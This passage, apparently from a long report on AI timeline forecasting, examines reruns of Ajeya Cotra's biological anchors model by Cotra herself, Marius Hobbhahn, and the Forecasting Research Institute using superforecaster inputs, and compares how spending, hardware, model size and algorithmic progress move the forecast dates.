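Cotra's new figures imply that TAI is much more likely in some years than in others:

| Period | Probability added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | 2 to 3 points |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 point |

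Several readers thought the dip between 2026 and 2030 made no sense. One suggested lowering the probability by 2026 to 5%, and another suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. A third replied that an early bump was possible if the rapid growth in training compute was about to end. Someone else did not want to smooth the curve if that meant losing Cotra's intuition that TAI might well arrive by 2026.

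Cotra defended the steep drop after 2040. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started from a low level, so each year brought a large increase in computation and a substantial chance of TAI. If TAI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep raising that amount as quickly. The reader who had raised the point agreed that growth would slow, but said that a drop this sharp requires confidence that it will slow almost exactly in 2040, because uncertainty about the year would smooth the curve.

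The spreadsheet only partly supports Cotra's reasoning. Its probabilities are highest for 2038 to 2045, at more than two percentage points a year, but they are still about two points a year around 2050, twice as much as in her 2022 figures.

A median alone leaves out all of this. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked for a title that included the word "median" and the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would conclude the world was safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman had removed "median" because the longer title did not fit on one line of the front page.

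### Pressure to update slowly, and quickly

Cotra suspected she might not have changed her forecast enough. The more she changed it, the less reasonable her earlier forecast would look, so she had a social incentive to change it slowly and hope that 2050 would turn out to be right.

She also described pressures toward shorter timelines. Most of her friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short, though most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have called them too short. Earlier dates made her career choices look better, and she spent far more time imagining fast AI progress than slow progress. She did not know how to correct for any of this. Her later forecasts suggest that slow updating was the larger problem.

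The new dates had little immediate effect on Open Philanthropy's grants. In theory they were a reason to spend more on AI risk relative to areas such as biological risk. But Cotra said that the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and evaluate grants, not of money.

### What came from the open files

Cotra thanked the researcher Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussions of the lower bar, Shulman and Kokotajlo for discussions of short-horizon training, and Shulman again for pointing out that progress depends on investment, a point that Davidson's research had developed further. These acknowledgements show that conversations influenced her, but she did not mention a rerun or an edited copy of the spreadsheet in any of them.

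The update's links to the open files are plausible but indirect. Cotra moved in the direction Kokotajlo argued for in 2020, and she adopted a GPT-N anchor after Eleni added one, but she did not credit the revised file. Either person could have influenced her without the open files, since Kokotajlo was discussing the subject with her anyway and Eleni had worked at Open Philanthropy.

The price correction has no evident outside source either. A LessWrong post called *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had appeared in February 2022, but Cotra does not mention it or any other critique when she explains the three factors. The files did let anyone apply the correction by multiplying one starting value by 9.4, and see the new curve without waiting for Cotra to publish another version.

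### Cotra's timelines since 2022

Cotra's forecast dates have continued to move earlier. In the November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, her median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, in about 2036. That level of capability resembles the one she used to define TAI in 2020.

She later said that her forecast reached a 25% chance about a year later than that of another AI forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, and that her median was one or two years later than his. In the December 2025 argument about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs, a participant calculated that this implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her original spreadsheet gives about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, so her probabilities had risen about fivefold.

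The comparison somewhat overstates the change, because Greenblatt's milestone was much weaker than TAI as the 2020 report defined it. One participant in the discussion thought the difference between the two definitions added only about two years to their own median. The spreadsheet's dates are also for an affordable training run, not for TAI.

In 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's timelines were "probably even shorter now". He judged that her forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar had been pretty close, and that her main error was assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the rate was about 200%. In August 2022 she had called for a better model of research progress, but she did not publish a new rate for algorithms.

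## Marius Hobbhahn's edited notebook

Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published the best documented rerun of Cotra's model by any individual. On 16 November 2022 he posted *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, with links to an edited copy of her notebook, the matching spreadsheets and a long document giving his reasons. His best-guess version has a median of 2036, sixteen years earlier than Cotra's. He wrote the post for a forecasting prize funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt five days before he published it.

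Hobbhahn started from the 2020 files, although he thought his objections also applied to Cotra's August 2022 update. He tried to change as few inputs as possible and produced three versions. The third, which he called his "independent impression", is his personal forecast and includes considerations that the model leaves out.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal |
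|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's speed relative to the brain's (orders of magnitude) | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Lifetime weight | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short-horizon weight | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Medium-horizon weight | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long-horizon weight | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
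| Genome weight | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution weight | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance by | about 2032 | about 2025 | before 2025 | about 2028 |
| 50% chance by | about 2052 | about 2036 | about 2032 | about 2041 |
| 75% chance by | about 2085 | about 2052 | about 2038 | about 2058 |

The weights in each column add up to 90%, so Hobbhahn kept Cotra's 10% for "none of these". His dates, like Cotra's, are for when somebody could afford the training run. He guessed that building the model and seeing its economic effects would take up to four more years. He also expected AI to become dangerous before it became transformative, and would not have been very surprised if the AI systems of 2033 caused more than $100 billion in damage.

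### Hobbhahn's reasons

Hobbhahn gave a transformative model about a third of the brain's computing speed, while Cotra gave it ten times the brain's speed. He argued that people learn under constraints that AI developers can avoid. A person can't study a thousand books in parallel or live for ten thousand years, so evolution may have made up for the shortage of data with a larger brain than the task would otherwise need. Brains also have to run on little energy, though Hobbhahn admitted that this could count against his estimate, since it may have made them very efficient already.

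Among Hobbhahn's reasons for a shorter algorithmic halving time was that progress seemed faster for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, than for the image classifiers in Cotra's main source. The fast end of his best-guess range is close to the 16-month halving time measured for those classifiers, which Cotra had lengthened.

Hobbhahn also wanted to count what he called "software for hardware": specialised AI chips, compilers, and programming libraries such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed. These overlap with other parts of the model. Cotra's price forecast had already allowed for chips designed for deep learning. A better compiler usually gets more computation out of the same chip, which raises FLOP per dollar without changing how many FLOP the training needs. If developers were using a third of a chip's theoretical speed, better software could at most triple the speed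 they got.

His other reason was that AI had begun to improve algorithms, for instance by finding faster ways to multiply matrices. The edited model has no separate term for this, so it can affect the forecast only through the shorter halving time. When a commenter argued that forecasters dismissed the idea of AI improving itself too readily, Hobbhahn replied that he doubted stories of enormous gains within days but expected automation to speed up research over several years.

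Hobbhahn cut the genome anchor's weight to 1% because he saw no good reason to equate bytes of DNA with a network's parameters. He reduced the evolution anchor's weight because gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and because developers can build in human knowledge that evolution had to discover. In the best-guess version, he spread the 16 percentage points this freed across the four remaining anchors. He doubled the lifetime anchor's weight and raised the three horizon anchors by similar proportions to one another, so he barely changed Cotra's view of how long the horizon is likely to be. Only the aggressive version shifts much of the weight to anchors that need little compute, with 56% on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors together.

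Hobbhahn thought that only one of his disagreements, slower hardware progress, made timelines longer. A commenter replied that chip prices could fall suddenly. Nvidia was charging $33,000 for an H100 chip, and the commenter thought it could charge $1,500 without a loss. A government that forced the price down that far would get 22 times as much computation for its money. The commenter equated this to nine years of progress. In Hobbhahn's notebook it equals about three, because spending is growing and algorithms are improving while prices fall.

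### The effect of a smaller model

The model's speed falls from ten times the brain's to a third of it, or by 1.5 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's formula, the parameter count falls by the same factor, from about 3e14 to 1e13, and the data requirement falls by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 orders of magnitude. Training compute therefore falls by 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 500.

That is nine halvings. On the short-horizon anchor in the early 2030s, Cotra's trends in prices, spending and algorithms together provide 1.23 doublings a year, so nine halvings bring the date forward by 7.3 years. Once algorithms reach their ceiling, prices and spending provide only 0.9 doublings a year, and the same reduction brings the date forward by ten years. The effect is larger still after spending reaches its cap. The table below keeps all of Cotra's inputs except the model's size.

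| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | With Hobbhahn's model size | Affordable, Cotra's size | Affordable, Hobbhahn's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2e28 | mid-2035 | early 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 6e31 | late 2043 | mid-2035 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2e35 | 2062 | 2044 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the model's speed, so they do not change. The short-horizon anchor ends up at 1e28 FLOP, almost the same as the lifetime anchor. About a third of its probability is then below 1e27 FLOP, in the range where Cotra had reduced the probability. Hobbhahn thought that reduction was too large, and found it at least conceivable that a GPT-5 or a third version of Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, would be transformative.

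The next table compares the changes using the same bell-curve approximation as for Shah's weights, with an algorithmic halving time of 1.45 years and Cotra's ceilings. With Cotra's inputs, the approximation gives a median of 2047, five years earlier than the spreadsheet's median, so it is better for comparing changes than for estimating when TAI will arrive.

| Change | Made alone to Cotra's inputs | Undone in Hobbhahn's best guess |
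|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 9 years earlier | 11 years later |
| New anchor weights | 3½ years earlier | 2 years later |
| Faster algorithmic progress | ½ year earlier | 2 years later |
| Slower hardware progress | 2½ years later | ½ year earlier |

The size of the model matters far more than anything else Hobbhahn changed. His case for shrinking it is reasonable but does not clearly support the full factor of 500. He argued that a smaller model could match a person because developers can give it more data, but in Cotra's formula the smaller model gets only about a sixteenth as much data. If the model shrank and the amount of data stayed the same, training compute would fall by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to four to five and a half years at the same rates. Hobbhahn could answer that even the reduced amount of data is at least a thousand times the billion seconds of experience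 a person has had by age 32. The brain's shortage of data would then be a reason to use a smaller model, but not to train it on more data than the formula requires.

The direction of the change is also open to dispute, because Hobbhahn replaces Cotra's tenfold penalty for human technology with a bonus and neither of them had a transformative model to measure.

### Whether the ceilings changed

Faster algorithmic progress changes Cotra's median so little because the model has ceilings on total algorithmic improvement. With a halving time of 1.45 years, the short-horizon anchor reaches its 100-fold ceiling by late 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor reaches its 1,000-fold ceiling by mid-2034. At Cotra's rates, both take until about 2040. By the late 2040s, the two sets of halving times therefore give nearly the same requirement. Without the ceilings, the faster rate alone would bring Cotra's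 median forward by about seven years.

Hobbhahn did not include the ceilings among his main changes, and his table has no row for them. He left "some smaller changes" to a linked document. His results suggest that he kept the ceilings at or near Cotra's values. The approximation gives a median of about 2034 with or without the ceilings, but its date for a 75% chance is about 2049 with Cotra's ceilings and 2041 or 2042 with none. Hobbhahn's published date for a 75% chance is 2052. The approximation tends to give dates that are too early, but an error of ten years is unlikely while algorithms are still improving quickly.

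The smaller model avoids this problem because it lowers the requirement itself, and the ceiling on algorithmic progress then applies to the lower figure. It also increases the effect of the algorithmic change. With the median now in the mid-2030s, algorithmic progress has only just reached its ceiling on the medium-horizon anchor, so reaching it sooner brings the median forward by about two years.

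### Fixed rates and too much confidence

Hobbhahn also criticised the model's structure, including in his own version. He thought its output was overconfident because important rates are "modeled as static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". The notebook has a wide distribution for the 2020 compute requirement, but the spreadsheet then projects the requirement and the price of computation along fixed paths, leaving out uncertainty about how fast algorithms and chips will improve.

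The effect of an error in a rate grows every year. If the algorithmic halving time could be anything from one year to four, the fast and slow cases, starting from 2020, differ by about one order of magnitude in 2025 and 3.4 orders in 2035. The 2035 difference is larger than the standard deviation of 2.6 orders used here for each anchor. A forecast that includes this uncertainty should give more probability to both very early and very late dates.

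Scott Alexander quotes the criticism with approval on Astral Codex Ten. He suggests that if the rates had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes as each input varies, might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. He also credits Hobbhahn with correctly guessing that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data. Hobbhahn's best-guess rate equals an improvement of 54% to 70% a year, well below the 200% Alexander reports for recent years.

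A sensitivity analysis would have had to look at more than the median. With Cotra's ceilings in place, the faster halving time moves the median by only six months, so an analyst might have concluded that the rate hardly matters. The effect is easier to see in the early years, with the probability by 2030 rising from about 9% to 13% in the approximation. The analysis would also have needed a distribution for the ceilings, which are fixed numbers too and which Hobbhahn did not mention.

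### The version widened by hand

Hobbhahn adjusted the personal version afterwards, rather than rebuilding the spreadsheet with distributions for the rates. He made it more uncertain and allowed for wars, pandemics, economic crises and unforeseen problems, which mostly make timelines longer. He found both the arguments for very short timelines and those for much longer ones convincing, and had no good way to choose between them.

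He did this partly by changing the anchor weights, so he told readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final distribution. The personal version gives the lifetime and short-horizon anchors 40% between them, compared with 34% in the best guess, yet its median is five years later. The slightly larger model and slower hardware progress more than offset the new weights, but in the approximation all the listed inputs together account for only about one of the five years. Most of the delay must come from adjustments that are not in the table.

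The personal version is only modestly wider than the best guess, taking 30 years to go from a 10% chance to a 75% chance instead of 27. Cotra's original forecast, which Hobbhahn called overconfident, takes 53 years, so both of his versions are more concentrated than hers. This is partly because he reduced the weight on the evolution anchor. His dates also fall mainly in years when spending is still growing quickly and algorithms are still improving quickly, so the same uncertainty about compute covers fewer years.

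### What Hobbhahn said about the rerun, and later changed

Hobbhahn wrote that his disagreements came before the date, and that he would have argued for longer timelines if they had pointed that way. Unlike Kokotajlo, he published the inputs, so readers can assess each one without relying on his account of which came first.

He also warned that he might have misunderstood the report or modified Cotra's code incorrectly. Anyone could check this by comparing his notebook with hers, but the discussion under the post was mostly about self-improving AI, its possible dangers and the cost of chips.

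Hobbhahn soon moved away from his personal forecast, which had a median of 2041. In an undated addition to the post, he wrote that the aggressive version now reflected his views best. His median for artificial general intelligence was 2030 or earlier, but he was confused about when it would transform the economy. In December 2023, thirteen months after the personal forecast, he added that even the aggressive version was too slow, and again gave a median of 2030 or earlier. He did not publish new inputs with either note.

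He also withdrew the objection about hardware. He had measured progress using 32-bit arithmetic, while AI developers had moved to less precise number formats and to tensor cores, parts of a chip built for the matrix calculations in neural networks. Allowing for both, he found that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Restoring Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time would move the median of his best guess only about six months earlier, so this correction explains little of his move to 2030.

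Conversations with Kokotajlo probably did more to shorten Hobbhahn's timelines. In a later review of *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn stood by most of his objections. He wrote that Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on the original post, had consistently better intuitions about timelines than anyone else he knew of. Kokotajlo's arguments had led Hobbhahn to shorten his timelines significantly several times.

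## Superforecasters' estimates put into Cotra's spreadsheet

Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn both got earlier dates than Cotra, but a rerun published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2023 gave a much later median of about 2090. Working with the researcher Rose Hadshar, the institute used Cotra's public spreadsheet as a template and replaced her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress with those of superforecasters. It kept her 2020 compute requirement and her anchor weights.

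Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that tracking accuracy can identify such people.

The forecasts in the rerun came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type, and later debated them in mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, but the rerun also depends heavily on forecasts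 for 2050, which the prizes did not cover.

### Three questions and five inputs

Three of the tournament's questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs to use, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each:

- What will be the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- How much will the computation for the largest AI experiment cost by the same dates?
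- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, have improved by the end of 2024 and 2030, compared with the 2012 classifier AlexNet?

The questions about price and spending each supplied a starting value and a rate of change, while the ImageNet question supplied only a rate. The median spending forecast for 2024 was $35 million. At the published doubling time of about 8.4 years, spending doubles 26 / 8.4 = 3.1 times by 2050, an 8.6-fold increase to about $300 million.

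The price conversion was less direct, because a chip's price gives a price per FLOP only if you assume how long the chip runs. The institute's figures were converted using petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 1e15 FLOP per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64e19 FLOP. At the median of 7e17 FLOP per dollar, a petaFLOPS-day costs about $123.

The table compares the results with Cotra's inputs, including her 2022 price correction.

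| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Tournament median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 3.8e18 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | – | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | – | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
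| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2–3.5 | – | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The last two columns use the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles. The aggressive column combines the lowest plausible prices with the highest plausible spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the conservative column does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. That is right only if the errors in all three inputs move together. If the inputs were independent, the chance of all three falling in their aggressive 5% tails would be one in 8,000, and the true interval would be narrower.

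Using one growth rate for the whole period also distorts the spending forecast. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was $100 million, so they expected spending to double every four years until 2030 and every 12 or 13 years after that. The spreadsheet uses a constant doubling time of 8.4 years, which gives only about $53 million in 2030. If the slower growth after 2030 continued beyond 2050, spending in 2090 would be $2.7 billion instead of the spreadsheet's $7.5 billion, which would delay the median date by another four or five years.

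The same simplification misled Kokotajlo. He extrapolated from the aggressive column and complained that even the boldest superforecasters expected only a $140 million run in 2032. Josh Rosenberg, who managed the institute's work on the comparison, pointed out that their 95th percentile for 2030 was already $250 million. Kokotajlo apologised for the error but still thought the forecasts were far too low.

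### Why the median moves to 2090

With these inputs, the spreadsheet gives the following chances that somebody can afford to train TAI:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Tournament, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

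For 2070, the tournament medians give about 35%. All the comparisons use Cotra's original forecast without her price correction, which would widen the gap.

Hadshar found that spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input, followed by the rate at which prices fall. Cotra's spending forecast reaches its cap of 1% of GDP, or about $510 billion, by 2050. With the tournament medians, the largest run that year costs about $275 million, nearly 1,900 times less. Each dollar also buys about a ninth as much computation. The largest affordable run is therefore about 1.3e28 FLOP, compared with 2e32 on Cotra's inputs.

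The slow growth in spending matters more than the low starting point. If spending started at $35 million but doubled every 2.5 years, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $36 billion. If spending started at Cotra's $1 billion but doubled every 8.4 years, that run would cost about $8 billion.

The aggressive column also shows how much the forecast depends on spending. It assumes cheaper computation than Cotra's 2020 inputs through 2050, and faster algorithmic progress. Yet it gives a 32% chance by 2050, compared with her 46%, because the largest training run still costs less than $1 billion. The price trend matters more later. By the mid-2070s, a dollar buys over a hundred times as much computation on Cotra's inputs as on the tournament medians.

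Algorithmic progress is the only input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, but the two forecasts are hard to compare. The superforecasters predicted efficiency on a single benchmark over six years, and the rerun applies their rate to every anchor until 2100. Cotra used longer halving times than those measured on such benchmarks.

Hadshar therefore tested a version with a similar adjustment. Cotra did not state her adjustment factor, so Hadshar guessed that her range had started at 14 months before she raised it to 24, a factor of 1.7. Multiplying 1.6 years by 1.7 gives a halving time of 2.72 years. The results barely changed because of the ceilings on algorithmic progress. The medium-horizon anchor reaches its 1,000-fold ceiling after ten halvings, which take 16 years at the unadjusted rate and 27 at the adjusted one. Algorithms stop improving on that anchor decades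 before 2090 in both versions.

The tournament's experts made forecasts about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but the model gave similar results with either group's median inputs. The experts' aggressive inputs gave 51% by 2050, the only tournament result above Cotra's. Only five or six of the people answering these questions were AI specialists, too few to analyse separately, so the expert figures also include specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

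### Forecasts already overtaken in 2023

Epoch AI had already published estimates for two of the inputs when the rerun came out. Hadshar gives the figures in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a personal assessment of the forecasts.

| Input | Epoch's estimate | Superforecasters, for end of 2024 | Cotra, for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4.2e18 | 7e17 | 3.8e18 (2022 figure) |
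| Most expensive training run | $50 million (GPT-4, 2022) | $35 million | $1 billion |

The best chips already provided six times as much computation per dollar as the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024, and nearly three times as much as in their aggressive forecast. Cotra's 2022 figure was also slightly too low, but it was bound to end up closer because the best price on record can only improve. Her original figure of 4e17 was further off than theirs.

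The conservative forecast looks even stranger, because it implies about 4e18 FLOP per dollar in 2050, slightly less than Epoch's estimate for chips available in 2023. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch looked at the best chip for the money, while the tournament question required a widely used processor.

Some of the error came from old data. On the original forum page, Hadshar quotes one team admitting that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question, and predicted higher prices than chipmakers had already achieved. The question was also about retail prices, whereas Cotra's 2022 figure included discounts. For the longer term, the superforecasters gave less weight than Cotra to new technologies such as optical computing.

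The spending forecast was also too low, though $50 million is within the superforecasters' 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. Many superforecasters had multiplied the cost of existing projects by a modest factor. Teams argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team cited the Chinchilla result and predicted that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Forecasters who expected more spending looked at what companies could afford, as Cotra had. Discussion did not correct the mistake. The experts, who began with much higher forecasts, lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

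Kokotajlo found the low figures baffling. He pointed out that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computation, and that many people had since taken GPT-3 as proof that scaling worked. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's larger investment and before anyone had serious information about GPT-4, so the figures were "still low, but not ridiculous". This lack of information is a better excuse for the 2024 forecast than for the long-run one. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, doubling about every seven months. Growth had been slower among the largest systems, but a doubling time of 8.4 years would still require the trend to end almost immediately. A 2025 review discussed on Astral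 Codex Ten found that even Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute.

The superforecasters also underestimated what AI would be able to do. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later analysis of the tournament's 38 resolved questions, found that they had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from AI experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This favours Cotra's method of extrapolating trends, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a rule.

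Hadshar expected Cotra to be closer on four of the five inputs and the superforecasters to be closer on algorithmic progress. On algorithms, Kokotajlo had drawn attention to newer research by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who found a halving time of nine months for image classifiers. Hadshar then made another rerun with personal best guesses:

- 6e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, with prices halving every 2.6 years
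- a $650 million training run in 2025, with spending doubling every three years
- algorithmic halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years

These gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's original forecast. Hadshar had worked with the institute since November 2022 and named this as a possible source of bias, but mostly sided against the institute's forecasters.

### The superforecasters' own answers

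At the end of the tournament, the institute asked the participants directly about advanced AI. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, about a ninth of the probability Cotra's model produces from the superforecasters' own inputs. Excluding the superforecasters who skipped this survey does not change the model's results.

One explanation is that the superforecasters reject Cotra's compute requirement. Based on their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they probably would not accept the model's assumptions. With the tournament inputs, the bell-curve approximation used for Shah's weights gives about 34% for 2070, close to the spreadsheet's 35%. To get 3.75%, a user would have to multiply every anchor's requirement by about 100,000 or raise the probability of "none of these" from 10% to about 90%. Kokotajlo's median suggests a change of similar size in the other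 direction.

Doubts about biology cannot fully explain the gap. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with an Epoch AI model that estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws rather than from the brain or evolution. The superforecasters' inputs move that model's median from 2036 to 2065 and give a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, which is even further from their own answer than the result from Cotra's model. If they reject the compute requirement, they must doubt a wider class of models than Cotra's.

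The superforecasters may also expect obstacles other than computation. The survey defined TAI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, and the median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, which is closer to the AGI definition, so 13% is in some ways the fairer figure to compare with 35%.

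Their other forecasts at least partly support this reading. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", a separately defined milestone, would exist by 2060. They also gave about a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but only a 3% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by then.

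But an ordinary delay between affording the computation and building the system would be too short to explain the 13%. With the tournament inputs, the model passes 13% in the early 2040s, so the delay would have to be nearly thirty years, whereas Shah's was five to ten.

Some of the answers also contradict each other. Superforecasters gave rapid growth a 3% chance by 2100 but gave TAI, which the survey defined as the same growth, a 3.75% chance by 2070, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The experts' answers were further apart, at 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain that difference. The wording of the questions may have mattered more than the dates, and the exact figure of 3.75% deserves little weight. Even so, the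 contradictions between the growth forecasts are far too small to explain the gap between 3.75% and 35%.

Superforecasters' opinions have changed since then. In a newer panel run by the institute, superforecasters asked about AI's likely importance at first most often chose "technology of the decade". *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that their most common choice is now "technology of the century", chosen by 43%.

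### One group's inputs in another group's model

The 35% figure describes a view that neither Cotra nor the superforecasters held, because the spending and compute inputs depend on one another. Cotra's spending forecast depends on TAI being a lucrative prospect, but somebody who gives TAI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070 has little reason to expect companies to spend that much. The rerun combines the superforecasters' low spending forecast with a compute requirement that would have given companies a strong reason to spend more.

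Kokotajlo called this a nice exercise that left out the most important input, the compute requirement. Hadshar agreed about its importance, but replied that moving the median from 2050 to 2090 is a large effect for anyone who shares Cotra's view of the requirement. Hadshar thought the other inputs were negligible for someone with Kokotajlo's view.

Another commenter disagreed, saying that spending this low would noticeably lengthen even Kokotajlo's timeline. The arithmetic supports this. Kokotajlo's median implies a requirement of about 1e29 FLOP, which falls to 1e27 once algorithms have improved a hundredfold. With the tournament medians, somebody could afford that in about 2040, ten years later. But the commenter added that if the superforecasters accepted Kokotajlo's requirement, they would probably forecast higher spending.

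A tournament could test this by asking for conditional forecasts, such as how much companies would spend on a training run in 2040 if most experts believed that 1e31 FLOP would be enough for TAI. The answers would fit Cotra's spreadsheet much better than forecasts from people who doubt that any affordable training run will transform the economy.

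## Which input moves the date most

Spending did most to push the tournament's median back to 2090, and a smaller model did most to bring Hobbhahn's forward to 2036. The blogger nostalgebraist instead argued that Cotra's forecast rests on Moore's Law, the continued improvement of computer hardware. Scott Alexander, reviewing the forecast in February 2026, attributed most of its error to algorithmic progress. Both arguments depend on limits built into the spreadsheet, especially its ceilings on algorithmic progress.

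### The forecast without better hardware

Nostalgebraist compared the chance of TAI by 2100 under different limits on FLOP per dollar. The chance was 34% if computers never improved and 52% if they improved 864-fold. The 864-fold improvement combines a 144-fold gain from conventional improvements with the sixfold gain that Cotra expected from chips designed for deep learning. The software engineer Dan Luu discussed the test in an appendix to *Futurist predictions* (2022) and reported a chance of 88% if computation is unlimited and free.

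| Total rise in FLOP per dollar | Chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold, roughly Cotra's cap | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

These percentages almost certainly come from Cotra's spreadsheet or a copy of it. The rough bell-curve approximation used for Shah's weights comes close to the first four rows, giving 31%, 54%, 70% and 82%. Luu found 88% too pessimistic for a world of free computation. Most of the remaining 12 points are probably the weight on "none of these", which more computation can't reduce.

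Luu concluded that the model deserved less confidence than a plain guess, because it depended so much on a hardware forecast by someone who was not a hardware specialist. The first version of the appendix also made the model look broken. It paired the 34% with a 144-fold improvement, so a further factor of six seemed to add 18 percentage points. A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, pointed out that the 34% was for no improvement, and Luu fixed the error. In the corrected version, each factor of ten in FLOP per dollar adds about six points, with no sudden jump.

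The commenter also denied that hardware drives the estimate. Seven orders of magnitude is a very wide range to test, and physics and ordinary extrapolation narrow it somewhat. Changing the hardware limit also has much less effect on the chance of TAI in the next ten or twenty years.

The next table checks that last point by stopping one trend at a time after 2025. It uses the same approximation, which gives somewhat higher probabilities than the spreadsheet.

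| What stops improving after 2025 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 54% | 82% |
| FLOP per dollar | 13% | 25% | 31% |
| Willingness to spend | 11% | 28% | 60% |
| Algorithms | 14% | 33% | 65% |

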